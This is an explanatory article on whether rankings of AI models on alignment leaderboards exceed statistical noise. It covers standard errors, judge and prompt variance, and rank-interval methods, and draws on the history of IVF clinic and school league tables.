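# Are rankings of AI models by alignment statistically distinguishable or mostly noise?

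## What an alignment ranking measures and how noise enters it

An alignment leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by a score for behavior such as honesty or reliably refusing harmful requests. "Alignment" means, roughly, that a model acts as its developers and users intend. Most readers look first at the order, which often depends on gaps of a point or less. The more noise the scores contain, the more likely the order is to change in a second test with fresh questions or a different grader.

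### From one scenario to a place in the table

Petrova and Burden (2026) describe how one such ranking is made in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They work at Prolific, which recruits people for research studies and publishes the ranking as the Alignment Leaderboard on its *Leaderboards* page. They put 904 scenarios to each target model (the model under test). In one scenario, a user presents a business whose finances do not add up, then claims experience at a startup accelerator to press the model into approval. The model passes if it keeps to its criticism and fails if it gives way to the credentials without new evidence.

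Many scenarios run over several turns, and a separate "referee" model decides whether the follow-up turns take place. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judges the conversation. It checks the response against criteria written for that scenario and gives it a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a pass. Petrova and Burden ranked 24 models by pass rate, the share of scenarios that the target model passes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with 90.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus second with 89.9%, which works out at 814 and 813 passes on 904 scenarios.

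### The error on a score

Few people care about those 904 scenarios for their own sake. They want to know how a model behaves in the countless similar situations that nobody wrote down. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds this into the arithmetic by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited number of questions would give. For a pass rate p on n scenarios it is

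√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true score.

If a model passes 70% of 100 scenarios, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%. With nine times as many scenarios and the same pass rate, the standard error falls by two-thirds to 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to 67–73%. The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. When they come in related groups, the real error is usually larger.

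A ranking depends on differences between scores, and these differences have their own standard errors. If two models near 70% each took a separate test of 900 scenarios, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.2 points, and the gap would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant at the 95% level. On a shared test a smaller gap is enough, because a hard set of scenarios lowers both scores and part of the sampling error cancels. Miller's formula for the standard error of the gap on a shared test is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual scenarios. If r is 0.5, the required gap falls to 3.0 points. That value is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of skills such as coding and mathematics,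 and found that on many of these tests the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of a single score, as it is here when r is 0.5.

### Ten identical models

Ranking models always produces a first and a last place, even when the models are equally good. If ten identical models, each with a true pass rate of 70%, take a test of 100 independent scenarios, chance alone will separate the top and bottom scores by about 14 percentage points on average.

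The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores can be calculated using d2, a constant from factory quality control. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines d2 as the expected range, from highest to lowest, of a set of draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it as 3.078 for ten draws. Multiplying that by the standard error of 4.58 points gives an expected gap of about 14 points. The highest-ranked model would typically score around 77% and the lowest around 63%, even with no real difference between the models. With 900 scenarios, the expected gap is still 4.7 points.

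This calculation treats the ten scores as independent, which is a little too pessimistic if all ten models are tested on the same scenarios and some scenarios are harder than others. If that shared difficulty accounted for a third of the variance, as it does in one of Miller's worked examples, the gap would be about 11.5 points.

A model's true rank is the place it would hold if every model's score were known without error. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) allows for ties by defining the true rank as a set of places. The set runs from one plus the number of truly better models to the total number of models minus the number of truly worse ones. Each of the ten identical models therefore has a true rank of "1 to 10", although its observed rank is a single number.

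When samples are small, chance alone can produce large differences in a ranking. Evans (2025), in *League tables*, simulated 15 therapists who each had a true success rate of 55% and saw between 19 and 47 clients. Their observed success rates ranged from 42% to 79%.

Identical models can also get different scores on live leaderboards. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered Aya-Vision-8B twice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They did not tell the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between.

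### Four sources of noise

A target model's score can change for several reasons even if the model doesn't, most obviously because the test uses different scenarios. Wang gives the example of two models that correctly answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, another draw of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so a lead of 2 means little. Revealing this noise takes more scenarios or different ones, because rerunning the same test will never show it.

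The target model's own randomness is another source of noise. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same scenario can yield a pass on one run and a fail on the next. Repeating each question reduces this noise. In an example where difficulty varies evenly across questions, Miller calculates that two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the noise when two models are compared on the same test, which makes repeated runs worthwhile. But Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once.

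Prompt wording also affects scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A shift of that size changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others.

The judge also adds noise, and on safety tests it can be the largest source. Messing had three judges score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt, on its own, accounted for less than 0.5%. But these are shares of the error in a score, and the ranking changes when a judge is stricter with some models than with others. A judge that is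 equally strict with all models lowers every score without changing their order.

Anand measured that component. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each in three set-ups) to questions from general chat benchmarks, which test the quality of answers and not alignment. Anand's yardstick was reliability, the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge, reliability cannot rise above

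V_system/(V_system + V_system×judge)

where V_system is the real variance between systems and V_system×judge is the variance due to judges favouring different systems. The number of questions does not appear in the expression, so adding questions cannot lift the ceiling. On the benchmark MT-Bench the ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of marking each on a scale, so the limit belongs to one way of using judges and not to AI judges in general.

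### Noise, bias and different quantities

Noise raises a score about as often as it lowers it and averages out over enough measurements, while bias shifts the score in the same direction every time. In Anand's side-by-side comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Collecting more comparisons in the same order would not reduce that advantage, but showing every pair in both orders balances it out.

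When developers publish only their best results, noise biases the published scores upward. A developer who enters two identical copies of a model and publishes only the higher score gains an average of 0.56 standard errors, or 2.6 points on the 100-scenario test above.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias can depend on the design of the test. If a single judge favors certain models, that preference affects the whole leaderboard and acts as a bias. Across a panel of varied judges, the preferences differ and partly cancel. Messing found that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as tests grow, because each added scenario narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from the judge and the wording. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the ordinary standard error was 53–70% too small.

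Two rankings can also disagree because they measure different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers five models on four safety benchmarks, and about 59% of the variation came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Some of that may be sampling error, since each benchmark has a limited number of items. More testing would reduce that error, but it cannot settle how much weight an overall ranking should give to resistance to flattery, which one of the four benchmarks measures.

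The same results can produce different rankings depending on how they are scored. In Petrova and Burden's table, Grok 4.1 ranks eighth by pass rate but would rank eleventh by average score on the 1–5 scale. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider one, so whoever publishes a leaderboard needs to state which kind of performance it ranks.

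### Three questions in one

The question of whether a ranking is mostly noise can mean at least three things: whether there is any real spread among the models, whether two given models are distinguishable (their difference is larger than noise can plausibly explain), and whether the top model is really first. The same table can support different answers to these questions.

In Petrova and Burden's table, the 24 models' pass rates range from 42.8% to 90.0%, a spread of 47 points. If every model had the same true pass rate, equal to the average of 64%, chance alone would spread their scores over about 6 points across 904 scenarios. So the models do differ, but only one scenario separates first place from second.

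*TraceDance* (2026) shows a different pattern in a ranking of nine models on 107 small benchmarks of how AI agents behave. To test the ranking's stability, the paper recalculated it 5,000 times, each time using 107 benchmarks drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws, but the next four models often changed places among themselves, as did the last four. The leader's interval (28.7–38.2%) overlaps the runner-up's (24.8–34.0%), yet its lead of 4.2 points is secure, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.6, because both models faced the same benchmarks. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) similarly found a clear winner among five models, but its tests could not tell the middle three apart.

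First place is the hardest of the three to establish. The leader has to beat every rival, and luck probably helped it rank first. Among the ten identical models, the winner's score is on average 7 points too high. A test that compares the leader with the runner-up as if the pair had been chosen in advance does not correct for this.

### Schools and hospitals

Governments faced all of these problems decades earlier, when they began to publish results for individual schools and hospitals. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) describes the simplest school ranking, which averages the pupils' exam results in each school and sorts the schools by their averages. An alignment leaderboard has the same structure, with scenarios in place of pupils and target models in place of schools.

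Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, warned that ranks are "particularly sensitive to sampling variability". Using exam results from English schools and colleges, adjusted for pupils' earlier attainment, they estimated that about two-thirds of all possible pairs of institutions could not be separated. They wanted to know how a school would do with future pupils, so they treated each year's pupils as a sample from a larger population, as Miller does with test questions.

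AI evaluators have some advantages over school inspectors. Schools teach different pupils, so a fair comparison has to adjust for intake, whereas every model can sit the same test. A model can also resit the test with no memory of the first attempt, which Wang notes people cannot do. But both evaluators and inspectors have to rank noisy averages, and statisticians working on hospitals and schools developed tools for this well before the first alignment leaderboard: intervals around ranks, shrinkage of noisy scores towards the average, and funnel plots, which show how much scatter chance alone would produce.

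## Fertility clinics: putting an interval on a rank

A rank calculated from a sample has sampling error, just like the score it is based on. That error is awkward to calculate because a rank depends on every score in the table and changes in whole steps. In 1996 Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed using a computer to generate thousands of plausible sets of scores, rank each set, and record the range of ranks each institution usually received.

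Goldstein and Spiegelhalter ranked 17 heart surgeons by their patients' death rates and put an interval on each rank. The surgeons came from a list of 87 that New York State had published by name. The intervals were so wide that only five of the 17 clearly belonged in one half of the ranking or the other. Critics had already noticed that 46% of the surgeons on the state's list switched halves within a year, and they suspected that the state had not adjusted properly for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that such switching was bound to happen when surgeons perform about equally well, so it didn't need that explanation.

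### Birth rates at 52 clinics

Two years later, Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied the idea to a complete national table in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*. The British regulator publishes each clinic's rate of live births per in vitro fertilisation (IVF) treatment started, adjusted for differences between patients such as age, cause of infertility and number of earlier attempts. The table they analysed covered 25,730 treatments at 52 clinics between April 1994 and March 1995.

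The clinics clearly differed. Their adjusted rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7%, around a national average of about 14%. If every clinic had the same true rate, two or three of the 52 confidence intervals would exclude the average by chance. Eighteen excluded it, with eight below the average and ten above.

To turn these rates into rank intervals, Marshall and Spiegelhalter used a simulation, which they explained with three imaginary clinics. Clinic A has a success rate of 4% (95% interval 3–5%), B has 5% (3–7%) and C has 6% (3–10%). The simulation goes as follows:

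1. Give each clinic a bell curve centered on its observed rate, with the standard error as its spread. For A, that is a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
2. Draw one rate at random from each curve. The first draw gave 4.69% for A, 6.36% for B and 7.85% for C.
3. Rank the three drawn rates. C came top in the first draw, but in the second (4.01%, 5.71% and 5.00%) B overtook it.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep every rank.
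5. Sort each clinic's 10,000 ranks and cut off about 250 at each end. The ranks that remain form the clinic's 95% rank interval.

Clinic C ranked first in 70% of the draws, B in 21% and A in 9%. Marshall and Spiegelhalter interpret these percentages as the probabilities that each clinic is truly the best of the three.

*TraceDance* used a similar method, the bootstrap, to recompute its ranking 5,000 times. The bootstrap resamples the patients (or the test scenarios) themselves, so it doesn't have to assume bell curves.

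### How wide the intervals were

Most of the 52 clinics had very wide rank intervals. Bourne Hall carried out 1,315 treatments, more than almost any other clinic, and ranked 25th from the bottom with a rate of 14.1%. Its interval ran from 15th to 36th. Newham General also ranked near the middle, but with only 68 treatments. Its interval ran from third from the bottom to third from the top.

The 18 clinics that differed from the national average all fell clearly in the top or bottom half. Only six of them could be placed more precisely, five in the top quarter and one, King's College Hospital, in the bottom quarter. Withington Hospital had the lowest rate, 4.9% against 8.6% at King's, but it had carried out only 147 treatments against 1,453, so the evidence that King's had a low rate was much firmer. Southmead General had the sixth-highest rate, 21.5%, but on only 82 treatments, and Marshall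 and Spiegelhalter could not be confident that it belonged even in the top half. The standard-error formula for a pass rate gives an error of about 4.5 percentage points for Southmead's rate and about 0.7 for King's.

A leaderboard that tests every model on the same number of scenarios avoids the problem of small clinics, but many models can still have similar scores in the middle of the table. Similar scores are what made Bourne Hall's rank so uncertain. In the fertility table, 23 of the 52 clinics had rates between 12.0% and 16.4%, so a small change in a clinic's rate could move it past a dozen others.

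Of the 47 clinics that also appeared in the previous year's table, only five had a statistically significant change in their birth rate: three got worse and two got better. Many more moved a long way in the ranking. The Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places after its rate dropped by 4.2 points, which was not a significant change. Among the clinics that moved 23 places or fewer, only two had a significant change in their rate. All three clinics that moved further had significant changes, the most dramatic being at the NURTURE clinic in Nottingham, which climbed 36 places to the top as its rate rose by 13.6 points.

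Still, the ranking as a whole was not mostly noise. The correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.65, which Marshall and Spiegelhalter called reasonably strong. But the ranking was a poor guide to whether a clinic in 20th place was better than one in 30th. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had similarly thought that a ranking of schools could be used to screen for a few extreme cases that needed a closer look, but not to judge individual schools.

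In a commentary published with the clinic study, Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee suggested sorting such tables by something other than performance, such as geography. If readers insisted on ranks, the publisher could print each clinic's rank for several recent years to show how much it varied.

### Why simulated intervals fail when scores are tied

The simulation centers each clinic's draws on its observed rate, so any luck in that rate stays in all 10,000 draws. This flaw matters when true scores are equal or nearly equal.

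The ten models in the previous section are identical, so each has a true rank of "1 to 10", and a correct interval for any of them has to include all ten places. But chance separates their top and bottom scores by about 3.1 standard errors on average. At that gap, the leader falls below the last-placed model in only about 1.5% of the simulated draws, and below all nine rivals even less often. A 95% interval cuts off the most extreme 2.5% of draws at each end, so the leader's interval leaves out tenth place. The last-placed model's interval leaves out first place for the same reason. The intervals therefore make the leader look better than the last-placed model, although the two differ only by luck.

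Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap does not converge to the correct distribution of ranks when true scores are tied, however large the sample. As the sample grows, the chance error in the observed scores shrinks, but the noise that the bootstrap adds shrinks at the same rate, so the chance error keeps distorting the estimated ranks. Their remedy is to draw samples smaller than the original, which adds enough noise to outweigh the chance error. They had to devise a separate tuning method to choose how much smaller these samples should be.

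Near-ties cause the same trouble as exact ties, which Hall and Miller accept may be unreasonable to assume. If two true scores differ by only a fraction of a standard error, the data look much as they would under a tie. A leaderboard that lists several versions of one model probably contains some near-ties. Bayesian methods, which use the data to update a prior assumption about the true scores, have a related weakness. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) points out that the usual continuous priors break any ties before the analysis begins.

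The flaw makes intervals too narrow, and Marshall and Spiegelhalter's intervals for fertility clinics were already wide, so it does not overturn their findings. The real uncertainty may be even greater in the middle of the table, where the clinics' results are close together.

### Counting the better and the worse

Another way to build a rank interval is to compare one clinic with each of the others and count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, without simulating any ranks. Chandra and Xie credit the statistician Sture Holm with a 2013 version of this method, and Neuhof and Benjamini apply that version to AI leaderboards.

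The interval is defined like a true rank, but it counts significant differences instead of true ones. The best rank in a clinic's interval is one plus the number of significantly better clinics, and the worst is the total number of clinics minus the number of significantly worse ones. Each other clinic that is not significantly different could rank above or below it, so each widens the interval by one place.

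The tests need a correction because there are so many of them. In a table of 52 clinics, each clinic is compared with 51 others. If all the clinics were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a typical clinic would seem to differ from two or three others, and each false alarm would wrongly narrow its rank interval by one place.

Holm's correction uses a p-value for each rival, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two clinics were equally good. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a 95% interval, the error allowance is 2.5% in each direction (better and worse). With four rivals, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.025/4, the next at most 0.025/3, then 0.025/2 and 0.025. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, and neither that rival nor any after it counts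 as different. This keeps the probability of any false alarm in each direction to at most 2.5%, even when the tests are correlated, as they are here because every comparison involves the same clinic.

Suppose five clinics have success rates of 20%, 17%, 16%, 15% and 11%, each with a standard error of 1 point, which is roughly the error for a clinic with 1,300 treatments. The standard error of the difference between any two rates is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points.

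Clinic C has a rate of 16%. Clinic A leads it by 4 points, or 2.83 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0023. That is below 0.025/4 = 0.00625, so A is significantly better. Clinic B leads C by only 1 point, and its p-value of 0.24 is far above 0.025/3, so the procedure stops. Since one clinic is significantly better, the best place C can hold is second. Clinic E trails C by 5 points (p = 0.0002) and is significantly worse, but D trails by only 1 point, which is not significant. The worst place C can hold is therefore fourth (5 − 1).

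The correction widens B's interval to include first place. A leads B by 3 points, with a p-value of 0.017. This p-value would be low enough to rule B out of first place without a correction, but it is above the stricter limit of 0.00625.

| Clinic | Success rate | 95% interval for this clinic alone | 95% intervals for all five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 17% | 1–4 | 1–4 |
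| C | 16% | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| D | 15% | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 11% | 5 | 5 |

Neuhof and Benjamini compared this test-based method with the bootstrap on simulated data for 10 or 30 models. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true rank 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the setting. When some models were tied, with exactly the same true score, the bootstrap intervals contained the full true rank only 66% of the time on average, against 98% for the test-based intervals. When there were no ties, the bootstrap also reached 98% and the test-based method 99.9%. The bootstrap therefore works well if the models all differ, while the test-based method is more cautious than necessary. Since nobody knows whether a leaderboard contains ties, the test-based method seems the better default.

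The extra caution need not cost much. Neuhof and Benjamini also calculated test-based intervals for 45 models from Chatbot Arena. About half of the intervals were identical to the ones Arena publishes, and the rest were wider, mostly by a few places. One version of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 27th–32nd to 25th–35th. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place under both methods. (They also build intervals for a model's rank on a new, unseen task, which answer a different question.)

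### One clinic or the whole table

In the table of five clinics, A's interval contains only first place, yet B's interval also includes first place. This happens because Holm's method sorts each clinic's comparisons by p-value, starting with the smallest, and loosens the threshold after each one passes. A is so far ahead of E, D and C that those three comparisons pass easily, so the last one, with B, only has to be below the full 0.025, and its p-value is 0.017. For B, the same comparison comes first and fails because the threshold is 0.00625.

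Both intervals are valid, because each carries a 95% guarantee for one clinic only. That is enough for a patient who already has a clinic in mind. Someone reading the whole table needs a stronger guarantee, since two or three of 52 separate 95% intervals could easily miss the true rank. So does a reader who picks out the winner after seeing the ranking, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that intervals for single models do not support such selection.

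Simultaneous intervals solve this because, in 95% of repetitions, they would all contain the true ranks. They require a larger gap before two units count as different. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) sets that gap with Tukey's honest significant difference test, which limits the chance of even one false difference among all the pairs. The five clinics in the example form ten pairs, so the required gap rises from 2.8 points for a single pair to about 3.9. A's 3-point lead over B is no longer enough, and A's interval widens to first or second.

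Al Mohamad and colleagues showed that their intervals are correct exactly as often as stated when all the institutions are equally good, and more often otherwise. They also tested a simulation method that other researchers had designed to cover all institutions at once. Its coverage fell below the stated level when the true scores were close together, and was lowest when they were all equal.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package for rank intervals and gives an example of both types, using 2018 mathematics scores for 37 countries from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, and its own 95% interval ran from 7th to 23rd. In the simultaneous set, Germany's interval ran from 7th to 24th. Ranks at the bottom of the table were much more certain. Colombia came last and its interval contained only 37th place, while the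 intervals for Mexico and Chile covered two places each.

Chetverikov and colleagues also list 12 countries that might belong in the top five, including Canada, Sweden and Slovenia. A list like this would probably be more useful for an alignment leaderboard than an interval for each model, since many readers mainly want to know which models could be among the best.

The PISA calculation treats the countries' scores as independent, which makes sense because each country tests its own pupils. AI models usually face the same scenarios, so their scores are correlated. The csranks software can account for this if the user supplies the correlations, and Neuhof and Benjamini account for it by comparing models scenario by scenario.

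### Overlapping intervals

Many leaderboards print a confidence interval next to each score, and readers tend to check whether two intervals overlap. If the scores are independent and their intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, but it may also be significant when the intervals overlap.

Clinics A and B in the example have ordinary 95% intervals of 18.0–22.0% and 15.0–19.0%. These overlap by about a point, but the 95% interval for the gap between the clinics is 0.2 to 5.8 points, which excludes zero. A is therefore significantly better for someone who had planned to compare only these two clinics.

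Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, because their errors partly cancel. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which treats A's score as being as far too high, and B's as far too low, as their intervals allow. Both rarely happen together. The correct limit for independent scores is 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, but 2.77 is enough for significance. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) gives the rule of thumb that the p-value is about 0.01 when two independent 95% intervals just touch, and about 0.05 when they overlap by half of one interval's margin of error.

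*A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2019) gives a real example of two averages that differ significantly even though their intervals overlap. In US census data, the average travel time to work was 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The two states' 90% intervals overlapped, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, so it was significant at the 10% level. When Wright, Klein and Wieczorek compared Colorado with the other 49 states and Washington, DC, and corrected for the 50 tests, the difference from Michigan was no longer significant.

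Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, proposed making the visual check work by shortening the intervals so that two of them don't overlap when the difference is significant. Each interval extends 1.39 standard errors (1.96 divided by √2) on either side of the mean, according to R-bloggers' *Independent measures (between-subjects) ANOVA and displaying confidence intervals for differences in means*. When the standard errors differ, no single multiple is exactly right for every pair, so Goldstein and Healy set the error rate to be correct on average over all pairs.

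Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used these shorter intervals for the exam results of schools in one English local authority, where an average of 44 students per school took the exams each year. One school could be distinguished from the top six and another from the top four, but no other pair could be separated. Such intervals suit parents choosing between two particular schools, but a reader who scans the whole chart for differences is making many comparisons and again needs a correction for them.

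Overlap is even less informative when AI models take the same test, because a smaller lead is then enough for significance. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, their ordinary intervals overlap until the lead is twice as large as significance requires. A leaderboard can avoid the problem by publishing intervals for the differences between models.

Rank intervals can mislead in the same way. In the table's simultaneous column, A's interval is 1–2 and C's is 2–4. Both include second place, even though A is significantly better than C. A would be second if B were truly the best clinic, and C would be second if B were truly worse than C, but A and C could not both be second.

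## School league tables: shrinking noisy scores before ranking them

The British government has published exam results for every secondary school in England since 1992, partly to help parents choose a school. The results are always out of date for that purpose. Parents choosing a school for a child starting in 2009 had to use the 2007 exam results, but their own child would not take the exams until 2014. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, calculated how much those parents could learn from the 2007 results.

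Leckie and Goldstein drew a random tenth of the English state secondary schools that had complete records for 2002 to 2007. The sample contained 266 schools, where 48,504 pupils took GCSEs (the exams at the end of compulsory schooling) in 2007. They predicted each pupil's exam score from test results at age 11 and background factors such as low family income and special educational needs. A school's score is the average gap between its pupils' actual and predicted results.

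### Why noisy scores should move towards the average

A school's score combines a real effect with the luck of one year's pupils. Let T be the variance of the real effects across schools and S the sampling variance of one school's score. Suppose we estimate the school's real effect by multiplying its deviation from the average by some number a. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)²T + a²S

The first part is the error from shrinking away real differences, and the second is the noise that remains. If a is 1, we keep the raw score and the error is S. If a is 0, we give every school the average and the error is T. The error is smallest when a = T/(T + S), which is the score's reliability. The best estimate is therefore

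group mean + T/(T + S) × (school's score − group mean)

and its expected squared error is S multiplied by the reliability, which is always less than S.

A school's sampling variance is the variance between pupils within a school divided by the number of pupils, so small schools' scores shrink more. Leckie and Goldstein estimated T, the variance between schools, at 0.046 and the variance between pupils at 0.397, on a scale where exam scores have a standard deviation of 1. The median year group had 190 pupils, which gives a reliability of 0.96. With 20 pupils it would be 0.70.

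This can change the order of two schools. Leckie and Goldstein (2011), in *Understanding Uncertainty in School League Tables*, used the government's own scale, on which the national average is 1000 and six points are worth about one grade in one exam per pupil. The variance between schools was 415.3 and the variance between pupils 4,426.1. With those figures, an imaginary school with 40 pupils and a raw score of 1030 drops below one with 200 pupils and a raw score of 1026:

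| | Small school | Large school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 40 | 200 |
| Raw score | 1030 | 1026 |
| Sampling variance (S) | 110.7 | 22.1 |
| Reliability | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Shrunken score | 1023.7 | 1024.7 |

Reversals like this happen only when schools have very unequal sizes and close scores. Leckie and Goldstein list 19 schools in Bristol, with between 47 and 210 pupils each, whose published scores already include shrinkage. School O, with 47 pupils, and school P, with 117, both have a score of 1009.6. Undoing the shrinkage would put O ahead, with about 1011.8 to P's 1010.5, and leave the rest of the order unchanged.

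### A small school that is really failing

One objection to shrinkage is that it can make bad small schools look better than they are. If a school has only 10 pupils and a raw score 40 points below average, its reliability is 0.48, so its shrunken score is only 19 points below average. If the school really is 40 points below, the parents who most need to know see only about half of the shortfall.

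But the raw score was not proof that the school was failing either. Its standard error is 21 points, so its 95% interval runs from 81 points below average to 1 point above. If the model is right, the mean true score of schools this size with this raw score is 19 points below average. Some of these schools are as bad as they look, and others are ordinary schools that had a bad year.

An inspector can also consider the probability that a school is far below average, as well as the single best estimate of its score. Under the same model, this school has a 48% chance of being at least 20 points below average, compared with 16% for a school we know nothing about. If missing a failing school is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, a 48% chance is a good reason to visit.

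The objection is stronger when the model is wrong. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter start by assuming that institutions are broadly similar once the analysis has adjusted for their intake. If small schools tend to be worse than large ones, the formula pulls their scores towards an average that is too high. Their scores should shrink towards the average for small schools instead. The formula would also shrink the scores of a few disastrous schools that don't fit the bell curve too much.

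### Predicting the year that matters to parents

The scores for the pupils of 2007 contained a lot of real information. Leckie and Goldstein could distinguish 168 of the 266 schools (63.2%) from the average. They could also distinguish between the two schools in 62.7% of all possible pairs, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The scores were much less useful for predicting 2014. The correlation between schools' effects was 0.89 for results one year apart but only 0.64 for results five years apart. Leckie and Goldstein had no data for a seven-year gap, so they used the five-year figure, which probably makes the predictions look better than they are.

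To predict a future effect, their formula multiplies the school's deviation by this correlation, ρ, as well as by the reliability. A school with 190 pupils then keeps only 61% of its deviation. The variance of the prediction error is

T × (1 − ρ² × reliability)

For that school, the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.167. Even an unlimited number of pupils would only reduce it to 0.165, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from change in the schools themselves.

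With these wider errors, only nine schools (3.4%) differed significantly from the average, and only 2.1% of pairs could be told apart. Leckie and Goldstein compared three schools near their university in Bristol. School G had a 69% chance of being the best of the three for the pupils of 2010, but only a 44% chance for those taking their exams in 2017.

So the 2007 table described that year fairly well but was a poor guide for parents. Whether a ranking is "mostly noise" depends on what the reader wants to use it for.

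### Expected rank

Sorting the shrunken scores is not the best way to estimate ranks. It gives the 19 Bristol schools the whole numbers from 1 to 19, however close their scores are. A school's expected rank is instead the average of its ranks over many simulated sets of true scores, the same simulations that produce rank intervals. It can also be calculated directly:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is truly better

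Leckie and Goldstein's figures for school G imply a 27% chance that school O is better and a 7% chance that school N is. G's expected rank among these three schools is 1 plus those two probabilities, or about 1.3. O's is 2.0 and N's is 2.7. If the data contained no information about which school was better, all three would have an expected rank of 2.

Expected ranks can also put schools in a different order from their shrunken scores. Schools O and P have the same shrunken score, but among all 19 schools P's expected rank is 7.8 and O's is 8.1. O has fewer pupils, so its true score is less certain. That moves its chance of beating each rival closer to 50% and its expected rank closer to 10, the middle of the table. O's shrunken score could be a few tenths of a point higher than P's and O would still have the worse expected rank.

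Shrunken scores minimize the expected squared error in the scores, while expected ranks minimize it in the ranks, so the choice between them depends on which error matters. Neither is designed to find the best school. A school with an uncertain score can have an unremarkable expected rank and still be more likely to be first than a school with a slightly better expected rank.

### What to adjust for

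Unadjusted exam results mostly reflect which pupils a school admits. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite a correlation of about 0.7 between pupils' reasoning scores at age 11 and their exam results at 16. In data on 325 schools and colleges, the correlation between average results at 18 and scores adjusted for earlier exams was only 0.59, so some institutions with good raw results had poor adjusted ones.

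Governments and researchers often call the adjusted score "value added". Goldstein and Spiegelhalter disliked the term and preferred "adjusted comparison", because the score only compares schools with one another. "Value added" comes from economics, where inputs and outputs are both measured in money. A reasoning test and an exam grade have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other to find what a school has added.

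Most researchers agree on adjusting for a pupil's own earlier results, but they disagree about whether to adjust for those of classmates too. Leckie and Goldstein found that pupils do better in schools with a stronger intake, even after allowing for their own earlier results. The difference between schools at the 10th and 90th percentiles of average intake was 0.28 standard deviations.

Leckie and Goldstein argue that, for a parent, good classmates are part of what a school offers, so adjusting scores for them removes information the parent wants. An inspector who wants to judge the teaching has more reason to adjust, because teachers don't choose their pupils' classmates. Even then, the effects of teaching and classmates are hard to separate, since a school's reputation affects who applies.

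The government's official score, introduced in 2006, did adjust for classmates, although ministers promoted it as a help to parents. The adjustment made a real difference to the ranking. Scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.83, and the 17 grammar schools in the sample, which select pupils by ability, did considerably worse with it. With the adjustment, the predictions for 2014 did not distinguish any school from the average or from any other school.

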